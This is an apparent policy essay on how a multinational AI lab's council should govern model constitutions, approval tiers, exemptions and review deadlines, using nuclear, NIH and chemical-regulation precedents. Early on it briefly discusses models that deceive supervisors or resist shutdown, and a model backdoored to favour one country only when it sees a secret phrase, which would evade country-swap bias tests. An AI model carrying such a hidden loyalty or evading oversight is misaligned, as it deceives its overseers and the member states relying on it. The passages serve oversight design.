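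MacAskill's draft reserves only constraints on this document, which is the right scope. If governments could edit the whole text, each might add a line about its borders, its history or its critics, and the members could trade these lines for votes on other matters. The council should fix a few points:

- The model may not favour or secretly serve any country, company or person, including the director.
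- It may not help anyone seize power illegally or attack a member state.
- It may not deceive the people who supervise it or resist a lawful order to shut it down.
- If instructions conflict, a published order of authority decides, and no single government can place itself at the top.

The director can write the rest and give notice of changes. This includes the model's tone and how it handles medical questions or political arguments. A government that thinks the model treats its country unfairly should be able to complain to the panel, but not dictate the answer.

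The one-way rule doesn't work for changes to a model's loyalty, because they can't be ranked by strictness. The host might consider a model safer if it obeys the host's police more readily, while everyone else might consider it more dangerous. Any change to the fixed points should need seven votes.

Approving the text does not ensure that the model follows it, since training can produce a loyalty that nobody wrote down. Staff can look for bias by swapping countries in otherwise identical requests. Ten member countries make 45 pairs, so running 20 scenarios both ways for each pair takes 1,800 requests, which a lab can easily run on every new model. But a model trained to favour one country only when it sees a secret phrase would pass this test, so inspectors also need the training data and the records of who changed it. Anthropic's planned AI search of its development records would also look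 for training that conflicts with its constitution. A multinational lab should let inspectors from several member states run such a search themselves.

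## Notification and exemptions for routine work

A lab does far more than its council can vote on, but the governments will still want to know about some of the rest. The founding agreement can sort the work into four tiers:

- **Approval first:** the director waits for a vote. The council can stop the work before it does any harm. The lab has to prepare a detailed request and wait for the next meeting.
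- **Notice before starting:** the director tells the governments and begins after a short fixed period, unless three of them call for a vote. The council gets a chance to object, and the lab only has to plan slightly further ahead.
- **Notice afterwards:** the director lists the work in a quarterly report. The council can't stop it, but can see trends and change the rules. Each entry takes staff a few minutes.
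- **No notice:** this costs the lab nothing, and the council learns of the work only if an inspector looks.

One drawback of notices is that each one shows ten governments what the lab is doing. A notice about a new training method should therefore state the method's purpose and the compute it needs, but not explain how it works.

Forethought's draft treaty sorts decisions only by the majority they need. Without a tier between requiring a vote and requiring nothing, a lab would have to either hold a vote on each borderline piece of work or leave the governments uninformed. American rules for nuclear plants and biology labs have long used finer categories, and their history shows where these can go wrong.

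### Changes at nuclear plants

An American nuclear plant's licence rests on a safety report, which describes the plant and analyses the accidents it could have. Under a rule called 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may change the plant or its procedures, or run a new test, without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). There are two exceptions. The operator needs approval to change the technical specifications in the licence, and for anything that meets one of the eight criteria in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the current text of the rule. A change meets them if it would:

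1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. make a new type of accident possible
6. make possible a malfunction with a new kind of result
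7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
8. depart from the methods of calculation that the safety report relies on

Staff first screen each change to see whether it could harm a safety function. If it could, they write an evaluation against the eight criteria. The operator keeps the records and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

Very few changes reach the regulator. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) gives staff estimates of about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year. A site requests a licence amendment solely because of the eight criteria about once every ten years. For a site with one reactor, that is about one request per 4,750 screenings. Most changes may be trivial, but operators who want to avoid a long review also have a reason not to find a problem.

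An AI lab could copy this method, replacing the safety report with the evidence the council saw when it approved the model. The fifth and eighth criteria would be especially useful. A model update should go back to the council if it creates a new kind of risk, even if every familiar risk has fallen, or if it looks safe only because staff changed the test.

### What went wrong at San Onofre

The best-known case in which the rule may have failed is the San Onofre plant in California. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators of two reactors there in 2010 and 2011. It needed amendments for some technical specifications but concluded that the replacement required no other approval. In January 2012 one of the new generators leaked. Very little radiation escaped, but more than 100 tubes had worn against each other, and the company permanently closed both reactors in 2013.

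The NRC's inspector general found that the company's screening had left out at least 14 changes to calculation methods. A former NRC official called the generators "basically unlicensable", according to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, defended the rule on the NRC's behalf, pointing out that the evaluation could not have considered a design error nobody had recognised. NRC inspectors who returned after the leak also agreed that the company had not needed a further amendment.

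Screening only determines whether a change needs approval, and it can't catch a flaw that the engineers who designed the change don't know about. But in a full review, engineers who had not worked on the design would have seen it and might have found the flaw.

Oversight after the fact did not make up for this. In 2009 inspectors examined the evaluation for one reactor and found nothing wrong with it. Over ten years the plant sent in six updates of its safety report, and NRC staff documented reviews of only two, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. In October 2016 the NRC decided that inspections were enough and stopped reviewing the summaries of changes that all plants must still send every two years. A founding agreement should name the person who reads the director's reports and require a written reply, or the reports will probably go unread.

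Inspectors also told the auditors that the official guidance did not clearly define "more than minimal", a phrase used in the criteria. One inspector with over ten years of experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to find out what it meant.

The rule also allows many minimal increases to add up to a large one, because staff compare each change with a safety report that already includes the earlier changes. Dapas and colleagues found a similar problem in the industry's guidance. Staff could read one sentence as letting them compare a new method of calculation with its previous version, even if the safety report still specified an older one.

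Asking for approval too often also has drawbacks. The NRC now says that some requests to change the certified design during construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia "may not have been important to safety". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the agency's July 2026 proposal to let operators make more changes without approval. Operators could use estimates of accident probability to show that an increase in risk is minimal, and could adopt some new calculation methods if the NRC had approved their procedure for checking them. The NRC had already relaxed the rule in 1999 by replacing a vaguer test, whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question", with criteria that allow minimal increases in risk.

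### Six tiers for altered DNA

The NIH, which funds much of America's medical research, has rules for experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. The 2024 version also covers synthetic DNA, has six tiers, and leaves most decisions to a biosafety committee at each institution (NIH, 2024).

| What the researcher needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Approval from the NIH director and the committee | Making a microbe resistant to a drug, if it isn't known to become resistant naturally and this could make a disease harder to control |
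| Approval from NIH staff and the committee | Inserting the gene for an extremely potent toxin, such as botulinum toxin |
| Committee approval before treating anyone | Transferring genes into people |
| Committee approval before starting | Adding DNA to a microbe that causes human disease |
| Notice to the committee on starting | Breeding genetically altered mice that need only the lowest level of containment |
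| Nothing | Copying an organism's own DNA within the same species |

The lighter tiers cover a lot of ordinary biology. MTSU's *Non-Exempt Experiments Summarized from the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists work with up to two thirds of the genome of certain viruses among the experiments that require only notification.

An AI lab could borrow several details from these rules. An experiment that fits an exemption must still follow the stricter rule if it also fits one of the top three rows of the table, but it is exempt if it fits one of the next two. According to *Exempt Experiment FAQs* (2017), only the NIH director, not researchers or local committees, can add an exemption by declaring a new class of experiment harmless, after taking advice and public comments.

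An experiment that matches one the director has already approved can skip the director's review, but NIH staff must decide whether it matches and check that no new information has changed the risk.

Over time the NIH has moved work into lighter tiers of review. An older table from Nova Southeastern University shows the NIH reviewing gene transfer into people before patients enrol, while the 2024 version leaves this to the local committee and other regulators. In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing the guidelines. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to natural pathogens but would let one committee member approve low-risk work, such as research with well-understood cell lines. The full committee would hear of each approval at its next meeting.

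The draft also narrows what institutions must report to the NIH. Under the comparison table from NIH (2026), an institution would normally handle an animal bite at one of the two lower containment levels itself, and would have to publish its report. The NIH probably concluded that such reports were not worth collecting centrally.

The draft has no tier for experiments that require notice when they start. Some work with altered mice now in that tier would instead need quick approval from a committee member, and work with altered plants would no longer be covered by the policy. Dropping the tier makes sense because a committee that hears of an experiment on its first day can't prevent it. The example lab's notices should therefore arrive before the work begins.

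### Models that resemble a safe one

The EU's code of practice applies a similar idea to models. A developer can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise expects if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must normally have been through the full assessment. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, and must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and must have no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk.

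Nobody seems to have published figures on how often developers use this rule, so its error rate is unknown. Its main weakness is that the developer makes the comparison itself, using quick tests that may miss the relevant ability. A multinational lab could have its expert panel check the comparison. It should also allow only fully assessed models to serve as references, so that small differences don't add up unnoticed over successive models.

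### Exemptions for the example lab

Lawyers call a rule that leaves out minor work a *de minimis* exemption. The example lab could have four:

- Small models: a training run is exempt if all the compute behind its weights comes to less than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Repeats: for 12 months after an approved run, the lab may repeat it with the same method, the same kinds of data and at most 10% more effective compute. The expert panel's staff decide whether a run is a repeat.
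- Bug fixes: the lab may correct a fault in a released model if the correction uses less than 1% of the original compute and leaves the safeguards at least as strong.
- Variants within tested limits: the lab may release a new version if no capability score is more than ten percentage points above that of the last model the council approved. The tools, safeguards and audience must also stay within that approval.

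Small models would need no notice. Each of the other exempt activities would get a line in the quarterly report, because they affect models that the council has voted on. As in the NIH's rules, no exemption would cover work that separately triggers review, such as weapons research.

Each exemption is open to abuse. A team could split its work, for example by training 12 specialised models at 9 × 10²³ FLOP each and using them together. Every run would be exempt, although the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The agreement should apply the limit to the combined compute of runs from the same 12 months if they share a project budget or if one product will use the results.

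Gradual drift over many updates is harder to notice because the lab may report each one honestly. The limit on capability scores already counts from the last approved model, and limits on other measures should too. If each update could make harmful answers 5% more common than in the previous version, they could be about 2.65 times as common after 20 updates (1.05²⁰). The lab could instead allow a total increase of 10% since the last approved version. It should also add up the compute used for bug fixes, so that a long series of fixes needs a vote once it reaches the existing limit of a tenth of the original compute.

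The most common problem will probably be self-classification, because a team that wants to start soon has an incentive to call its work a repeat of something already approved. For each exemption, the team should write a short screening record explaining why the work meets every condition, and someone outside the team should sign it. The screening at the San Onofre nuclear plant left out changes it should have mentioned. An AI lab can make such omissions much less likely by using software to compare the approved version with the new one and list every difference in code, data and settings.

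The panel should then audit a sample of the records. If 5% of the exemptions are wrong and the panel checks 60 at random, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 45%. To catch rarer errors, the panel should take half its sample from work just below a limit. The auditors also need enough time and expertise to recognize errors in the records they check. At San Onofre, the NRC's inspectors picked the right file but missed the omissions.

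Staff who fear blame may instead report everything. Each year the council should review which notices led to a question or a vote. It can move a type of notice to a lighter tier if none has led to either for two years, and it can narrow an exemption if audits keep finding errors in it. Approvals under the NIH's draft lapse after three years at most, but an AI lab's exemptions should lapse after one unless the council renews them, because a model that is harmless at 10²⁴ FLOP this year may not be next year.

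### One year of work

Recent releases give a rough idea of the pace the council would face. Between May and November 2026, OpenAI released at least five models: GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6 (counting its three sizes as one), GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic released at least four between April and November: Mythos, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. That is about six to nine a year for each company, not counting small updates. Three of OpenAI's five were versions for cybersecurity work, and a version that refuses less would need a vote at the example lab.

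Suppose the example lab handles 2,730 pieces of work in a year: 400 training runs, 30 releases and updates, 300 other experiments and 2,000 requests for special access. The table shows how a loose, a middle and a strict list would sort them. The middle list follows the rules suggested so far. The numbers are invented, but a real lab could replace them with its own. "Report" means the lab gives notice afterwards.

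| Work | Items | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more | 2 | Notice first | Vote | Vote |
| Runs of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 8 | Report | Notice first | Vote |
| Runs of 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 40 | None | Report | Vote |
| Smaller runs | 350 | None | None | Notice first |
| First releases at a new capability level | 2 | Vote | Vote | Vote |
| Releases with weaker safeguards or a wider audience | 4 | Notice first | Vote | Vote |
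| Other releases and updates | 24 | None | Report | Vote |
| Experiments that can't stay sealed or that set a new high in weapons ability | 2 | Vote | Vote | Vote |
| Other experiments that the panel reviews | 58 | Report | Report | Vote |
| Experiments that need no review | 240 | None | None | Notice first |
| Access outside the approved classes | 16 | Notice first | Vote | Vote |
| Access to internals or with fewer safeguards, within a class | 384 | None | Report | Vote |
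| Other access within a class | 1,600 | None | Report | Report |

The votes would come unevenly. If the council approved both large runs in March as part of the annual plan, and a new model came out after the June meeting, requests for access and for special versions would peak in September. The last column assumes an eight-hour meeting with no other business.

| List | March | June | September | December | Whole year | Time per vote at the busiest meeting |
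|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 hours |
| Middle | 5 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 26 | 48 minutes |
| Strict | 96 | 130 | 183 | 131 | 540 | Under 3 minutes |

Votes on weights, military use and the safety policy would come on top of these.

The strict list would also take the most staff time. If a request for approval takes staff 40 hours, a notice two hours and a line in the report five minutes, the strict list takes about 22,900 hours a year, or 13 full-time jobs. The middle list takes about 1,230 hours and the loose one 210. The delays would be a far greater burden than the paperwork, since the strict list would hold up 540 pieces of work for an average of 46 days each.

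Under the middle list, each quarterly report would have about 527 entries. No minister will read that many, so the council should get the totals and a page of unusual cases, and inspectors should get the full list.

The middle list is the best starting point for ten governments that don't yet know how far they can trust the director. Access requests account for 16 of its 26 votes, and the council could reduce that number by creating a new class whenever several similar applicants appear. If the whole workload doubled, the September meeting would have 20 votes with 24 minutes for each, about as many as it could handle properly.

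The loose list requires a vote on only four decisions, but it is more defensible than that makes it seem, because three governments could force a vote on any of the 22 decisions that require advance notice. It would suit a lab whose members all have staff who can judge a notice within days. Smaller members may lack such staff and would then depend on larger ones to object for them.

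## Review deadlines and what happens when governments do not answer

Governments that don't reply can stall a lab even if the list produces only 26 votes a year. The founding agreement therefore needs a deadline for each kind of request and a rule for what happens when the council misses it. The request can count as approved ("deemed approval" in legal terms), count as refused ("deemed refusal"), or pass to someone else, such as the expert panel.

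Under deemed approval, governments that oppose a project must organise before the deadline to stop it. Deemed refusal shifts that work to the governments that support the project, and lets a few others block it by not answering.

### Clocks already in use

| System | Period | If the reviewers reach no decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU merger control | 25 working days, then 90 more for difficult cases | The companies may merge |
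| New drug trials in the United States | 30 days | The trial may start |
| US screening of foreign investment | 45 days, then up to 45 more | A divided committee sends the deal to the president, who has 15 days |
| NATO's silence procedure | Set each time, from hours to days | The allies have agreed |

The 25 working days for a European merger review begin only when the European Commission has a complete file. Companies often spend months discussing drafts with officials first, which makes the actual wait much longer than the legal deadline. Once the period has begun, the Commission can suspend it only in exceptional cases, such as when a company fails to supply information and the Commission has to demand it by formal decision. If the companies offer concessions or agree to more time, the first review can last 35 working days and the in-depth review up to 125.

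The American investment committee, by contrast, can reject a filing if the companies don't answer a question within three business days. When the committee needs more time, companies often withdraw their filing and submit it again, which restarts the clock. In December 2024 the committee could not agree on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel and passed the case to President Biden, who blocked the deal 11 days later.

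Under the drug rule, a company may start a trial 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. After a hold, the company must wait until the agency says it may proceed. A lab could similarly treat silence as consent until three governments object, and as refusal after that.

At NATO, an official circulates a draft decision, which the allies adopt unless one of them objects ("breaks silence") by the deadline. An objection reopens the discussion. Shipping treaties also treat silence as acceptance, but they give governments many months to object. NATO can use much shorter periods because every ally keeps a permanent delegation at its headquarters. A lab whose member governments have no delegates with authority to vote should not use such short periods.

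### American chemicals law before and after 2016

The best test of these defaults is the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, because Congress changed the default but kept the 90-day deadline. Under the original law, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and could start if the agency had not acted by then. Since June 2016, the company has had to wait for the EPA to decide on the chemical's risk, even after the 90 days have passed.

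The current law, in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, lets EPA extend the review period by up to 90 days for good cause. If EPA still misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, unless the company caused the delay, and it must still decide. The company cannot proceed until it does, so a missed deadline is in practice a deemed refusal with no end date.

| | Before June 2016 | Since June 2016 |
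|---|---|---|
| Notices with a formal finding on risk | About 20% | All |
| Orders that restricted or blocked a chemical | 4% of notices | 45% of completed reviews |
| Notices withdrawn | 5%, as EPA prepared to act | 21% of completed reviews |
| Reviews finished in 90 days | Not needed to go ahead | Under 10% (2017–2022) |
| Notices of new chemicals a year | 589 (2015) | 167 (2024) |

The earlier figures come mostly from EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, which counts 40,151 notices, 1,729 orders and 2,082 withdrawals since 1979. The later outcomes, up to April 2025, come from EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Their categories don't match exactly, but the rise in restrictions is too large for the mismatch to explain.

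The old default let through chemicals that nobody had examined closely. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, found that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. EPA mostly predicted a chemical's effects from those of similar chemicals, and the auditors concluded that EPA's reviews gave only "limited assurance" of catching risks. EPA had good reason to drop many notices after a quick look. But in *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff, Ph.D* (Freedhoff, 2026), the head of EPA's chemicals office under President Biden recalled that in other cases the agency did not know enough to be sure, and the 90 days ran out before it could act. This evidence does not measure how much harm the unexamined chemicals did.

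The new default led to a backlog. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) reports that EPA had 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May 2026, of which 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. Of the 19 manufacturers interviewed for GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 reported delays, and six said the delays gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones. That can also reduce safety when the new chemical is the safer one. One executive told Congress that his company had nine notices pending since 2020 and 2021, including one for a biodegradable substance (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA*, 2026).

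The slow reviews are probably part of the reason new notices have fallen, as industry argues, but notices halved between fiscal years 2018 and 2019, just as EPA raised its fee from $2,500 to $16,000.

Companies also cause some of the delay. In April 2025, 136 of the 427 notices under review were waiting for a company to send information or sign an order. *Myths and facts on TSCA’s case review and reauthorization timelines*, a fact sheet from the environmental group EDF, gives a higher figure of 278 reviews that had waited on companies for over a year, though that count may include reviews that have since ended.

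The chemical industry wants deadlines it can rely on. A draft House bill would have made EPA assign a health assessor within ten days, meet the company within 30, and explain each missed deadline. Freedhoff, by contrast, thinks the main problem is a lack of staff and money, and warns that letting reviews expire automatically would bring back the weaker system. Congress postponed the changes before the midterm elections and extended EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026).

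Both sides are partly right, because Congress changed the default without providing for the extra work. EPA says its workload grew about fivefold, and Freedhoff recalls that the agency had told Congress the new law would only confirm its existing practice. If an AI lab's founders decide that a missed deadline counts as a refusal, they need to pay for enough reviewers to meet the deadline.

### A rule for choosing the default

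Let q be the chance that the council would have refused a request if it had answered. L is the loss if the lab wrongly goes ahead, and D is the cost if it wrongly waits. Deemed approval is better when

q × L < (1 − q) × D

Suppose the council would refuse one request in twenty, so q = 0.05. If L is five times D, the left side is 0.25D and the right side is 0.95D, so deemed approval is better. If L is 100 times D, the left side is 5D and the right side is still 0.95D, so deemed refusal is better. The two sides are equal when L is 19 times D.

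Nobody can precisely measure the loss from a wrong approval (L) or from delay (D), but the founders often need only a rough ratio. No plausible D justifies deemed approval for publishing weights, because wrongly published weights stay public forever, while a wrongly delayed customer loses only a few weeks.

The value of q is hard to judge because unanswered requests may differ from the rest. If any three governments can object with one email, a request that none of them opposes is probably safer than average. But if reviewers run out of time on the most difficult requests, as the EPA sometimes did, the unanswered ones are more dangerous than average.

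The formula also leaves out conditions, which matter more than refusals in the chemicals data. Since 2016 EPA has restricted 1,001 chemicals and blocked only 23, and a court overturned nine of the orders that blocked them. Suppose the council would refuse 5% of requests and attach conditions to another 40%, and that going ahead without those conditions causes a loss of 3D. With L at five times D, the expected loss from deemed approval rises from 0.25D to 1.45D, which is more than 0.95D. The agreement can avoid most of this loss by attaching standard conditions to every deemed approval, such as a cap on users and an end date.

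When wrongly approving or wrongly refusing a request would do serious harm, the agreement can require that an unanswered request go to another body for a decision. The expert panel suits technical questions, and a special council meeting suits political ones. Each referral needs its own deadline and default outcome so that the request does not stall again.

### Three approvals for one model

Delays add up when one model needs several approvals. Suppose the example lab needs a vote to train a model, another to release it, and a third to offer cybersecurity firms a version with fewer safeguards. If the reviews run one after another, they take 90 days in total at 30 days each, and 270 days at 90 days each. Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and many models stay competitive for less than 270 days.

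The lab can save much of this time without giving the governments less time to read. The council can review the release and the cybersecurity version together, since most of the evidence is the same. The director can file the training request 30 days before the chips are available. The director can also file the release requests 20 days before the last tests end. Each row below adds one of these changes to the row above.

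| Arrangement | Days lost with 30-day reviews | Days lost with 90-day reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 90 | 270 |
| Both release requests together | 60 | 180 |
| Training request filed 30 days early | 30 | 150 |
| Release requests filed 20 days early | 10 | 130 |

The last change works only if the review period can start before all the test results are in. In a 30-day review, the final results would arrive on day 20, leaving the governments ten days to consider them. If a late result crossed a capability threshold, the 30 days should restart from the day it arrived.

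A council that meets four times a year can't keep to a 30-day deadline through its ordinary meetings. Delegates need to be able to vote in writing, and three governments should be able to call a special meeting by video.

### How review clocks fail

If reviewers decide when a file is complete, they can delay the start of the review indefinitely. The agreement should include a checklist for each kind of request. The panel's staff would have three working days to name anything missing. If they named nothing in that time, the file would count as complete. Deemed approval is safe for this step because the council can still refuse the request itself.

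Questions can have the same effect. Ten governments that each send a list of questions every week could keep a review clock stopped for months. Any government should be able to ask questions, but the panel's staff should combine them into one list by day ten. The clock would stop only if the director took more than five days to answer. A second list could cover only what the answers revealed.

Applicants sometimes agree to a pause because they expect a refusal if they insist on the deadline, which leaves them little real choice. EPA often gets a company's permission to go past its 180-day deadline, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. A director who depends on the council for a budget would be in a similar position to these applicants, so the agreement should limit all pauses and extensions combined to 30 days, even with the director's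 consent.

Deemed approval can also push reviewers into refusing. Under the US Clean Water Act, a state loses its say over a federally licensed project, such as a dam, if it doesn't act on a request within a year. States that run short of time sometimes refuse "without prejudice", which lets the applicant try again. For dams on the Klamath River, California and Oregon instead agreed with the power company that it would withdraw and resubmit its request every year to restart the deadline. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the two states had lost their right to decide.

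Any three governments should be able to get one extension of 15 days if they state in writing what they still need to know. This would be more honest than issuing a refusal they don't mean. A refusal would still have to name the criterion that the request failed to meet.

The director can abuse deemed approval as well, for example by filing eight requests just before the summer holidays. The agreement could limit the director to three open requests that are subject to deemed approval. It should also require the director to list every deemed approval at the next council meeting, where the governments could revoke it.

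Finally, a government may never reply to any request. If two of the ten governments do not vote and the others split six to two in favour, a request that needs seven votes fails. For decisions that the lab can reverse, the agreement could require two thirds of the votes cast, as long as at least seven governments vote. Six votes out of eight would then be enough. For decisions about model weights, military use and changes to the safety policy, the lab should still need seven votes, because the governments that did not vote would also have to accept the result. A government that misses three votes in a row should have to name a new delegate.

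### Deadlines for the example lab

| Decision | Deadline | If the council does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Work that needs only notice beforehand | 14 days | Goes ahead |
| Ordinary interface access outside the approved classes | 21 days | Approved on standard conditions, unless an excluded state controls the recipient |
| Other access outside the approved classes | 30 days | Refused |
| Annual compute plan | 60 days | Last year's limits continue |
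| Large training run outside the plan | 30 days | The expert panel decides within 10 days |
| Restarting a run that test results have paused | 7 days | Special meeting within 7 days, then refused |
| Release that needs a vote | 30 days | Special meeting within 14 days, then refused |
| Programme of AI-run research | 30 days | Refused |
| Experiment that needs a vote | 30 days | Refused |
| Looser number in the safety policy | 28 days | The old limit stays |
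| New military use | 60 days | Refused |
| Publishing weights or giving anyone a copy | 90 days | Refused |

The most common deadline is 30 days, which is also the longest preview the US government requests from developers under its June 2026 order. The panel should be able to approve training runs only up to twice the size of the largest run the council has approved, so that a much larger run can't go ahead just because governments didn't answer.

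The paused run has the shortest deadline because waiting can waste so much computing time. If the run used all 100,000 chips, each day of waiting would waste 2.4 million chip-hours unless the lab had other work ready. The run should still stay paused if the government does not answer in time, because experts have already confirmed that the model crossed a threshold. The director can reduce the idle time by keeping a queue of approved smaller runs for the chips.
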